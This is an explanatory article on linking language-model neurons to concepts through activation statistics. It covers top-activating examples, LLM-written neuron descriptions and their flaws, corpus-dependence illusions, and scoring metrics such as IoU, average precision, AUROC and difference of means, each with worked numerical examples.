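# Linking neurons to concepts by their activation statistics

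## Neurons, concepts and the idea of co-occurrence

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, for each piece of input. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Training, rather than a person, determines what each one responds to, and it leaves no record of this. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, includes a family of methods that try to find this out with fairly simple statistics. A researcher runs text through the model, notes when each neuron is active, and looks for a property of the text that is present when the neuron is active and absent when it is not. The property, or concept, may be grammatical (being a verb), topical (naming a country) or the language of the text. For example, the researcher would label a neuron "French" if it were active on French text and hardly ever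 on any other.

### From a text to an activation

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward block then processes each vector separately. Because attention has already run, the same neuron can respond differently to "bank" in a text about rivers and in one about loans, so an activation is always a response to a token in its context. Most attempts to name neurons focus on the feed-forward blocks, which hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster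 and colleagues, 2020).

The plain version of the block, leaving out constant terms, is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $f$ is the activation function, which acts on each number separately. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The model multiplies that column with $x$ entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the sum through $f$; the result is the neuron's activation. With the older choice of $f$, called ReLU, a positive sum stays as it is and a negative one becomes zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is also the activation. A second neuron,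 with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a negative sum from the same inputs and so an activation of zero.

What the activation does next is easier to see with the block's output as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. The block multiplies $v_j$ by $a_j$ and adds the result to the output, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons in each, 65,536 in all. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so it is ordinary for hundreds of neurons to be active at the same token.

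Newer models replace ReLU with smoother functions. Two common ones are GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, and Swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\Phi$ and $\sigma$ are curves that rise from 0 to 1. Both curves are positive everywhere, so the activation has the same sign as $z$ and "above zero" still has a clear meaning. However, an inactive neuron outputs a small negative number where ReLU would output exactly zero.

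A larger change came with gating. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested blocks with a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(f(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The sign $\otimes$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The gated blocks predicted missing text better than plain ones of equal size. Shazeer offered no explanation, attributing the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that SwiGLU, the variant with Swish, has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use the variant with GELU.

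A neuron in a gated block has two values that could be called its activation. One is the gate activation, the output of $f$. The other is the gate-up product, which is the gate activation times the matching entry of $xW_{\text{up}}$, and only this product scales $v_j$. Researchers differ on which one they use. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count a neuron as active when its gate activation is above zero, and most work on language neurons does the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, mean the product when they refer to a layer's neurons.

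The gate activation and the product can have opposite signs on the same token. If the sum on the gate side is 2, Swish gives a gate activation of 1.76, and multiplying it by an entry of −1.5 from $W_{\text{up}}$ gives −2.64. If the gate sum is −1 and the other entry is −3, Swish gives −0.27 and the product is +0.81. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strongly negative product does not mean the neuron is inactive, because the block then subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, over all neurons and seven languages together, the gate activation is positive about 25% of the time and the product about 50%. A rule that calls a neuron active above zero therefore selects a minority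 of tokens when applied to the gate activation and about half when applied to the product.

Some authors use "neuron" even more broadly. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component's output, so one attention head in the older model BERT has 64 neurons. Researchers still usually study the hidden units of the feed-forward block.

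### The table behind the methods

The survey formally defines a neuron as a vector of activations over a dataset, with one entry for each word. Placing these vectors side by side gives a table with a row for each word and a column for each neuron. One more column records whether the concept is present. The numbers below are invented.

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Noun? | French? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
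| The | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | no | no |
| cat | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | yes | no |
| sleeps | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | no | no |
| Le | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | no | yes |
| chat | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| dort | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | no | yes |

Neuron 1 activates strongly on the two nouns and neuron 2 on the three French words, while neuron 3's activations match neither concept. The activations do not depend on the concept columns, so researchers can run the model once and reuse the activations for every labeled concept. When a concept applies to a whole phrase or sentence, they first combine the activations over its words.

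Real tables are too large to write down. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens in each of seven languages, and the smallest of their LLaMA-2 models has about 352,000 neurons, so the full table would have roughly 250 trillion cells. A program can avoid storing them by keeping a running count, for each neuron and language, of the tokens on which the neuron was active, which requires about 2.5 million counts.

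Such counts fill a much smaller table. Take 1,000 tokens, 200 of them French, and one neuron:

| | French | Not French | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Inactive | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The neuron is active on 75% of the French tokens and 5% of the others, and 79% of the tokens that activate it are French. This last figure depends on the make-up of the corpus. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens were French and the neuron responded at the same rates, it would be active on 15 French tokens and 49 others, so less than a quarter of the tokens that activate it would be French. Published scores differ in which of these proportions they use. They also differ in how they treat the size of an activation, which the four cells do not record. Some count the neuron as active only when its activation is far above zero, and others use the activation values directly,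 without a threshold. All of them measure co-occurrence, which is a correlation between the neuron's activity and the concept in one particular corpus.

### Searching from the neuron and from the concept

Sajjad and colleagues divide these methods by where they start. In concept search, a researcher picks a neuron, sorts the rows of the table by its activation, and looks for what the top rows have in common. This requires no concept column and can reveal something nobody thought of beforehand, but a person or a program has to read the examples and name what they share. Neuron search starts with a labelled concept and ranks all neurons by how well their columns match it. It doesn't require anyone to read examples, and it scales to whole models. However, it can only find concepts that somebody has labelled, and it always produces a top-ranked neuron, even when no neuron matches the concept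 well.

Both directions are older than the transformer and come mostly from computer vision. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed crowd workers the 60 images that most activated it, cropped to the relevant region, and asked for the common theme and any images that did not fit it. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Many of the themes in the later layers were objects, although the training labels named only scenes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes the same kind of experiment with labels instead of workers. It scores every unit of a scene classifier against 1,825 visual concepts by how much the regions where the unit is active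 overlap with the regions where the concept appears. The study listed matches with an overlap of at least 4%, and its best-known result, an airplane detector, had an overlap of 9.0%.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied text networks that read one character at a time, trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They coloured each character by a cell's value and found one cell whose value fell over the length of a line and others that stayed active inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters. Geva and colleagues also used top examples to interpret the feed-forward neurons of a transformer.

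Single neurons later came to seem less useful as units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and similar networks, trained to re-express a layer's activity in terms of a large set of learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a reason to keep studying neurons as well. They examined 13 transcoders, which are similar networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block, and found that near the end of the model about half of the features active at any time were close copies of single neurons. In their tests, a neuron's strongest activations were also about as coherent as those of a learned feature, but neurons were less coherent than features when weaker activations were included.

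### Other ways to study a neuron

The survey sorts the literature into five groups and calls the statistical approach "corpus-based". Visualisation, which Karpathy and his colleagues used, means looking at a neuron's activations over individual texts and judging what it responds to. This is quick and often a good start, but it is subjective and no one can do it for an entire model. Ranking the texts first reduces the reading, so visualisation combines well with the corpus-based approach.

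Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from activations, then use its weights to rank the neurons. Unlike a score computed for each neuron separately, a probe can take many neurons into account together. However, a successful probe may have memorised its task during training without drawing on anything the model had encoded.

The survey's fourth group of methods links neurons to the model's output. An intervention changes a neuron's activation while the model runs, most simply by setting it to zero, and measures the effect on the output. A saliency score estimates how much a neuron's activation contributed to an output, using gradients or by passing relevance backwards through the network. Sajjad and colleagues note that such a score identifies neurons that matter for a prediction but not which concept they represent. The last group is mixed and includes clustering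 neurons by their activations and generating artificial sentences that maximize a neuron's activation.

Studies often combine these approaches. Tang and colleagues, for instance, select neurons using activation counts, then set them to zero to see in which languages the model performs worse.

### Language as a concept

For most concepts, filling in the extra column of the table takes a lot of work, because a person or another program has to mark every verb or every airplane. The image collection on which Zhou and colleagues checked their object detectors had 8,220 fully annotated pictures. Labelling tokens by language takes almost no work. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia texts, each in a single language, and gave every token the label of its text, which let them label hundreds of millions of tokens.

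Languages are also alternatives to one another, so a researcher can compare a neuron's activity across seven of them, whereas most concepts allow only a comparison between presence and absence. Tang and colleagues' score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), relies on comparing activity across languages. Language is also easy to detect in the model's output. After an intervention, a researcher can measure how much worse the model predicts French than Spanish, or run an automatic language identifier on the text it generates.

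However, the free label is coarse because it applies to the whole text. A date, a comma or the name "Toyota" in a French article therefore counts as French in the table.

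## From a neuron to a concept: reading its most activating inputs

In concept search, a researcher ranks inputs by one neuron's activation, keeps the top k (often 10 or 20), and names the property they share.

Kádár and colleagues (2016) did this by hand for a recurrent network in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates its hidden units after each one. They trained one part of the network to predict features of a photograph from its caption, and another part to predict the caption's next word. For each unit, they sorted every position in a set of captions by activation and read the last three or five words before the top 20 positions. For one unit in the photograph part, these included "cables on it" and "cell phone calculator and gum", which suggested home electronics. A unit in the next-word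 part was most active on a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

The length of the window affects what a reader can find. Another unit was moderately active at "broccoli" in one caption, dropped for "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Its top five-word contexts all contained several foods, but a reader who saw only the last word would have concluded that the unit responded to potatoes.

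### Replacing the reader with a test

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues automated this reading for convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a text. For each unit, they took the sentences with the highest average activation and used a parser to split them into nested phrases. Every word and phrase became a candidate concept. For example, "John hit the balls" gives "John", "hit", "the", "balls", "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence, and a second program adds the word parts "ball" and "s".

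They then repeated each candidate until the text was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball ..."), fed it to the network and scored the candidate by the unit's mean activation. The three highest-scoring candidates became the unit's concepts. One unit's concepts were "sure", "know" and "aware", and another's were "1999", "1969" and "1992".

Na and colleagues used repetition so that short and long candidates could be compared fairly, after simpler scores had failed. One of these scores was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase occurs in the top sentences with how often it occurs anywhere. It favours rare phrases. With ten top sentences, a long phrase that occurs once in the entire corpus, in one of those ten, outscores a word that occurs in all ten and in one sentence elsewhere. The researchers also tried deleting each candidate and measuring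 the fall in activation, but deleting "hit the ball" also removes "hit", so longer phrases again had an advantage.

However, Sajjad and colleagues warn that the repeated text is often ungrammatical, and that the method may pick out neurons that respond to repetition. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the same letters recur at short intervals. Almost any repeated candidate would activate it, especially a short one, so the method would return three short words as its concepts even though its activation doesn't depend on their meaning.

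Na and colleagues checked their concepts with a selectivity score:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_s a_u(s) - \min_s a_u(s)}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's average activation on sentence $s$, $\mu_+$ is its mean over texts with the concepts, and $\mu_-$ is its mean over training sentences without them. Repeated concepts gave the highest selectivity, well above a single instance of each. The study's explanation is that a unit's activation grows as its concept appears more often, but a unit that responds to repetition itself would produce the same result. Ordinary training sentences that contained a concept are better evidence. They scored lower than the repeated text but above random sentences in every dataset.

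A candidate concept also has to be a piece of text. The top sentences for one unit shared a tone but no particular wording, so the method could only list phrases such as "very disappointing".

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can read the examples and describe in its own words what they share. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 first saw excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. In a separate step it saw only the description and a set of evaluation excerpts, and predicted the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between prediction and reality:

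$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ the predicted one, and a bar marks an average over all tokens. Only the pattern counts, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for real activations of 10, 20 and 30 score a perfect 1.

Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which replaces the real activations in the running model with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Because this test was expensive, they mostly relied on the correlation.

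OpenAI, where the team worked, said in its summary that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". The method also did worse on larger models.

### How much a high score is worth

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fitted the description.

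On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the text that matched their descriptions, and only half of the text that activated them matched those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores were in a narrow range above 0.8.

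Huang and colleagues explain how a faulty description can score so well. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has five top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never lowers the score.

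They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour. In one example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but the experimenter sets a neuron to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. The actual tests changed groups of neurons at once, chosen by the score of a matching description. Except for neurons described as responding to numbers, these groups had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Groups chosen by how well their activations tracked a labelled set of tokens had a much larger effect. This favours searching from the concept over searching from the neuron, at least for finding neurons that the model uses.

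In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another weakness in the scores. On 400 of the neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160, while a rule that ignores the description scored 0.227. The rule predicts 1 on every token of the first five excerpts in the published file, which lists each neuron's most activating excerpts first, and 0 on the rest. GPT-4 did not see that order, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 made its predictions. But it shows that a score of this size can come from telling active excerpts from inactive ones, without identifying which words in them matter.

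The descriptions still contain some information. Chen had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, predict activations for the same neurons, and it scored 0.197. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, the score fell to 0.017.

Newer scoring methods have similar problems. In "fuzzing", a language model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of a sparse autoencoder. The software had cropped almost every activating excerpt so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false examples) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code because the records did not include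 them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that description scores often do not distinguish trained models from ones with random weights.

### The top of the range and the choice of corpus

Some of the problem comes from the examples themselves, and no scoring method can fix that. In a gated model, an average neuron has a gate activation above zero on about a quarter of tokens, or about 25 million times in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The top 20 examples don't show how the neuron behaves at ordinary levels of activation.

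The choice of corpus matters just as much, because a neuron's top sentences can support a different confident label in each corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Its top sentences in a set of Quora questions were all about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events, and in novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

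To see how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and treated each of the 768 coordinates of a sentence's vector as a neuron. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten top-activating sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. They also looked at 29 sets of random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was random or top-activating. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A neuron also had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, since arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce such lists about as often.

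Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so if one lies at the far end of a direction, its neighbours usually do too, and the top ten look alike whatever the direction encodes. The four corpora also occupy separate regions, so each has different sentences at the far end. Unusual sentences fill many of the top-ten places. In the Quora set, the most outlying 1% accounted for 48% of all top-ten entries, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when they removed these outliers. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

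For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences by activation into five equal groups and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance, which would give 1.7% in one corpus and practically none in all four, so some neurons do track something general. However, most of the relationships visible in one corpus did not carry over to the others.

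That result came from one older model, and the neurons were coordinates of its output vectors, not hidden units of its feed-forward blocks. A similar instability has since been found in sparse autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) ranks features by their descriptions' scores and finds that the top group can overlap with the original at close to chance level after changing the corpus, or even after just drawing different examples from the same one. Average scores hardly change, so a study that reports only averages would miss this instability. Changing the corpus may reveal real differences in what a feature does, but drawing new examples from the same corpus should make no difference.

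Identifying language neurons depends heavily on the choice of corpus, because a ranking can only include inputs from that corpus. Bolukbasi's annotators recorded "Spanish" and "non-English" as patterns for the novels but not for any of the other three corpora.

### Wider samples and new inputs

Many researchers still work from a few top examples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a language model the five most activating samples of each feature, asks for a one-sentence description, and then checks it against further activating samples and random ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. This step is easy to add here and would have immediately exposed the problem with neuron 221.

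Sampling from the whole range of activations addresses the other fault. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by a feature's highest activation in each, adds a bin of documents where the feature is inactive, and shows a language model examples from every bin. The model then tests the description by predicting which bin a document came from. A description that fits only the highest activations would fail because it doesn't help the model identify the middle bins. Human judges can do similar work, but they are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses 180 inputs per neuron with three raters for each, at about $2.20 per description, and the expected error in the resulting correlation is still 20% to 25%.

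Inputs that almost fit a concept help show its limits. Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't". Its top examples all contain "stop", but a description that mentions only this word would be too broad. A sentence with "stop" but no "don't" would leave the neuron inactive, showing that the description needs to be narrower. Bills and colleagues tried a similar approach after noticing that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. They asked GPT-4 for counterexamples, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description, which raised the scores.

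Other methods test a hypothesis on newly written inputs. In SASC, described by Atkinson and Feucht, a language model summarises the short phrases that most activate a neuron, then writes text that fits the summary. The summary's score is how much more this text activates the neuron than unrelated text does, in standard deviations. On artificial test functions with a known answer, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, and about 67% when the researchers restricted the corpus or added noise.

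Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do the same for image classifiers. They first drop neurons whose strongest responses barely exceed their usual level. For each remaining neuron, they cluster the top 20 images, so that one neuron can have several concepts, and propose labels for each cluster. An image generator then draws new pictures of each label. One neuron's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". New pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time and pictures of beards only 26%, so the beard label was probably an accident of the original images. Across a standard classifier, their concepts activated the neurons 86% of the time, against 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead is expected because they use the same test to discard bad labels.

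These tests cover only what activates a neuron. *ADAG* (2026) adds a second description, based on which next words the neuron makes more or less likely. Other researchers have stopped using top examples and instead train a model to put activations into words directly. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses a version in which one model describes a layer's whole activation vector and another reconstructs the vector from that description. At the largest scale, the reconstructed vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variance, but the descriptions also contained false claims about the input text, and further training did not make these less frequent.

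## From a concept to its neurons: overlap, average precision and mean difference

Neuron search requires a score for how well a neuron's activations match a concept's labels. Four scores are common in the literature, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a neuron has activations of 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2 on four tokens that have the concept, and 2.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 on six tokens that lack it. The neuron matches the concept fairly well, but one token without the concept has the second-highest activation, and one token with it hardly activates the neuron.

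### Overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap score from the early image studies. It requires a threshold $\tau$ above which the neuron counts as active:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{number of tokens that are active and have the concept}}{\text{number of tokens that are active or have the concept}}$$

With a threshold of 1, the example neuron is active on four tokens, three of which have the concept. Five tokens activate the neuron, have the concept, or both, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.60.

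Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use an invented "pet" neuron to explain why the union belongs in the formula. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. Every image that activates it shows an animal, so the share of active images that show the concept is 1 for both "animal" and "pet". The neuron is also active on every dog, so the share of concept images that activate it is 1 for both "dog" and "pet". The overlap is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.50 for "animal".

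The overlap depends on the threshold. In the token example, lowering the threshold to 0 gives an overlap of 0.50, and raising it to 2.2 gives 0.20. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) follows Network Dissection, an earlier procedure for image networks, and sets each neuron's threshold so that the neuron is active on 0.5% of image positions. This makes neurons with different activation ranges comparable, but it limits the overlap for common concepts. In a corpus with equal amounts of seven languages, French makes up 14.3% of the tokens. A neuron active on 0.5% of the tokens can't have an overlap with French above 0.035, even if it is active only on French. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the overlap for activations between two thresholds, so a researcher can also score weaker activations.

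### Combining concepts

Single labels often fit poorly, so Mu and Andreas match neurons to logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because there are too many formulas to try, they score all the single concepts, keep the ten best, extend each with one more concept, and again keep the ten best. This can miss the best formula by discarding a shorter one that would have led to it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem with a search that is guaranteed to find the highest overlap.

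Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 neurons of a scene classifier, with 1,105 labelled concepts. The best single concept for each neuron had an overlap of 0.059 on average, and the best formula of up to ten concepts had 0.099. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an overlap of about 0.05. A longer formula covering tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluding football fields, raised it to 0.17. Some increase is inevitable, because the search can always keep the single concept and chooses longer formulas by their overlap on the same images.

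They also read the formulas of 128 neurons and judged 69% to be meaningful combinations. The other 31% each included at least some unrelated concepts. Some of the meaningful formulas looked odd at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which seems to describe vertical rails. The dataset has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only approximate the concept with objects that have them. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method requires images in which someone has marked the regions that show each concept.

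For text, Mu and Andreas used a network that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were common words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the proportion of words that the sentences share. One neuron had an overlap of 0.239 with a formula that mostly required "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence. Such words often indicate a contradiction in this dataset, so the neuron seems to reflect a shortcut. Another neuron had a much higher overlap, 0.586, with a formula that required a noun in the first sentence and excluded "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, but Mu and Andreas marked its role as unclear.

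Almost every sentence contains a noun, so the formula "contains a noun" will overlap with any neuron that is active on most inputs. If the formula is true of 70% of inputs and the neuron is independently active on 70%, the expected IoU is 0.49/0.91, or about 0.54. At 5% each, it would be about 0.03. An IoU therefore means little unless we know how common the concept is and how often the neuron is active.

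*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating that the formulas reflect how the model works. Mu and Andreas did use the formulas to choose words and image patches to insert into inputs, and could often change the model's prediction in the expected direction. But changing the input affects many neurons at once, so this doesn't isolate the contribution of the neuron a formula describes.

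### Average precision and AUROC

Ranking the tokens by activation removes the need for a threshold. To compute average precision, a researcher goes down the list from the highest activation, stops at each token that has the concept, and notes what share of the tokens so far have it. The score is the mean of these shares:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

where $P$ is the number of concept tokens and $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th one in the list. In the example they are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.75.

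AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler interpretation than its name suggests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen token without it:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a_i > b_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = b_j]\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ are the activations on the $P$ concept tokens, $b_j$ are those on the $N$ other tokens, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The concept activation of 3.0 is higher than all six activations on other tokens, 2.0 and 1.5 are each higher than five, and 0.2 is higher than three. The concept activation is therefore higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, or 0.79.

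Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used average precision to look for what they call expert units. They treated each neuron as a ready-made sentence classifier and took its highest activation on any token as its response to the sentence, so one strongly activating word is enough for a high response. They collected 1,641 concepts, each a particular meaning of a word, and for each concept 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and up to 1,000 that don't.

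For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences did not contain the word. For the other 297, they contained it with a different meaning, such as "note" meaning a musical pitch rather than a reminder. In RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, almost every concept in the larger group had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90. The best scores for the 297 harder concepts varied widely, and many of these concepts had no neuron that scored well. A neuron that responds to the spelling "note" would score well on the easier test but fail the harder one. A high score therefore shows only that the neuron separates the concept from the negative examples the researcher chose.

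In later work on toxic language, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, switched to AUROC. Their dataset had 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences. An uninformative neuron would have an average precision of about 0.20 on it, but would have about 0.60 if the toxic sentences made up 60% of the data. Its AUROC would be 0.50 in both cases. This fixed reference point was useful because they weakened each neuron in proportion to how far its AUROC exceeded 0.50, multiplying its activation by

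$$1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5).$$

The example neuron would keep 42% of its activation, and a neuron that classified perfectly would keep none. Suau and colleagues report that AUROC and average precision behaved similarly on their data, where a fifth of the sentences were toxic.

### Difference of means

The fourth and simplest score subtracts the neuron's average activation on other tokens from its average on concept tokens. In the example, the average is 6.7/4 = 1.68 on concept tokens and 3.4/6 = 0.57 on other tokens, so the difference is 1.11.

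Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call their version Probeless because it doesn't train a probe. It also works for attributes with more than two values, such as grammatical gender or language:

$$r_n = \sum_{z,\,z'} \big|\,q_n(z) - q_n(z')\,\big|$$

where $q_n(z)$ is neuron $n$'s average activation on words with the value $z$. The sum covers all pairs of values, so a neuron scores highly if its averages are far apart. It doesn't have to single out one value. Suppose one neuron averages 2 on French and 0 on both Spanish and German, while another averages 2, 1 and 0. Both have the same Probeless score, although only the first looks like a French neuron. In fact, with three values the score depends only on the highest and lowest averages.

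Probeless uses absolute differences, so it also gives a high score to a neuron that is less active on the concept than elsewhere. Average precision and AUROC rank such a neuron at the bottom.

The mean difference also depends on the size of the activations, whereas AP and AUROC depend only on their order. If the highest activation in the example were 30 instead of 3, the mean difference would rise from 1.11 to 7.86, while AP and AUROC would stay the same. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten would also multiply its mean difference by ten. Ranking neurons by mean difference can therefore favour those with large activations. Na and colleagues divide by the neuron's range in their selectivity score, which corrects for scale but leaves the score sensitive to a single extreme activation.

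Antverg and Belinkov tested Probeless on multilingual BERT and found that it often selects the same neurons for an attribute in different languages. In layer 7, for example, 70 of the top 100 neurons for singular and plural in Spanish were also in the top 100 for French, compared with about 13 expected if both sets were chosen at random from the layer's 768 neurons.

### When the concept is rare

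Now suppose that every token without the concept occurs ten times, with the same activation each time. The neuron responds to each kind of token as before, but only 4 of the 64 tokens have the concept.

| Score | Original 10 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, threshold 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 19/24 = 0.79 | 190/240 = 0.79 |
| Mean difference | 1.11 | 1.11 |

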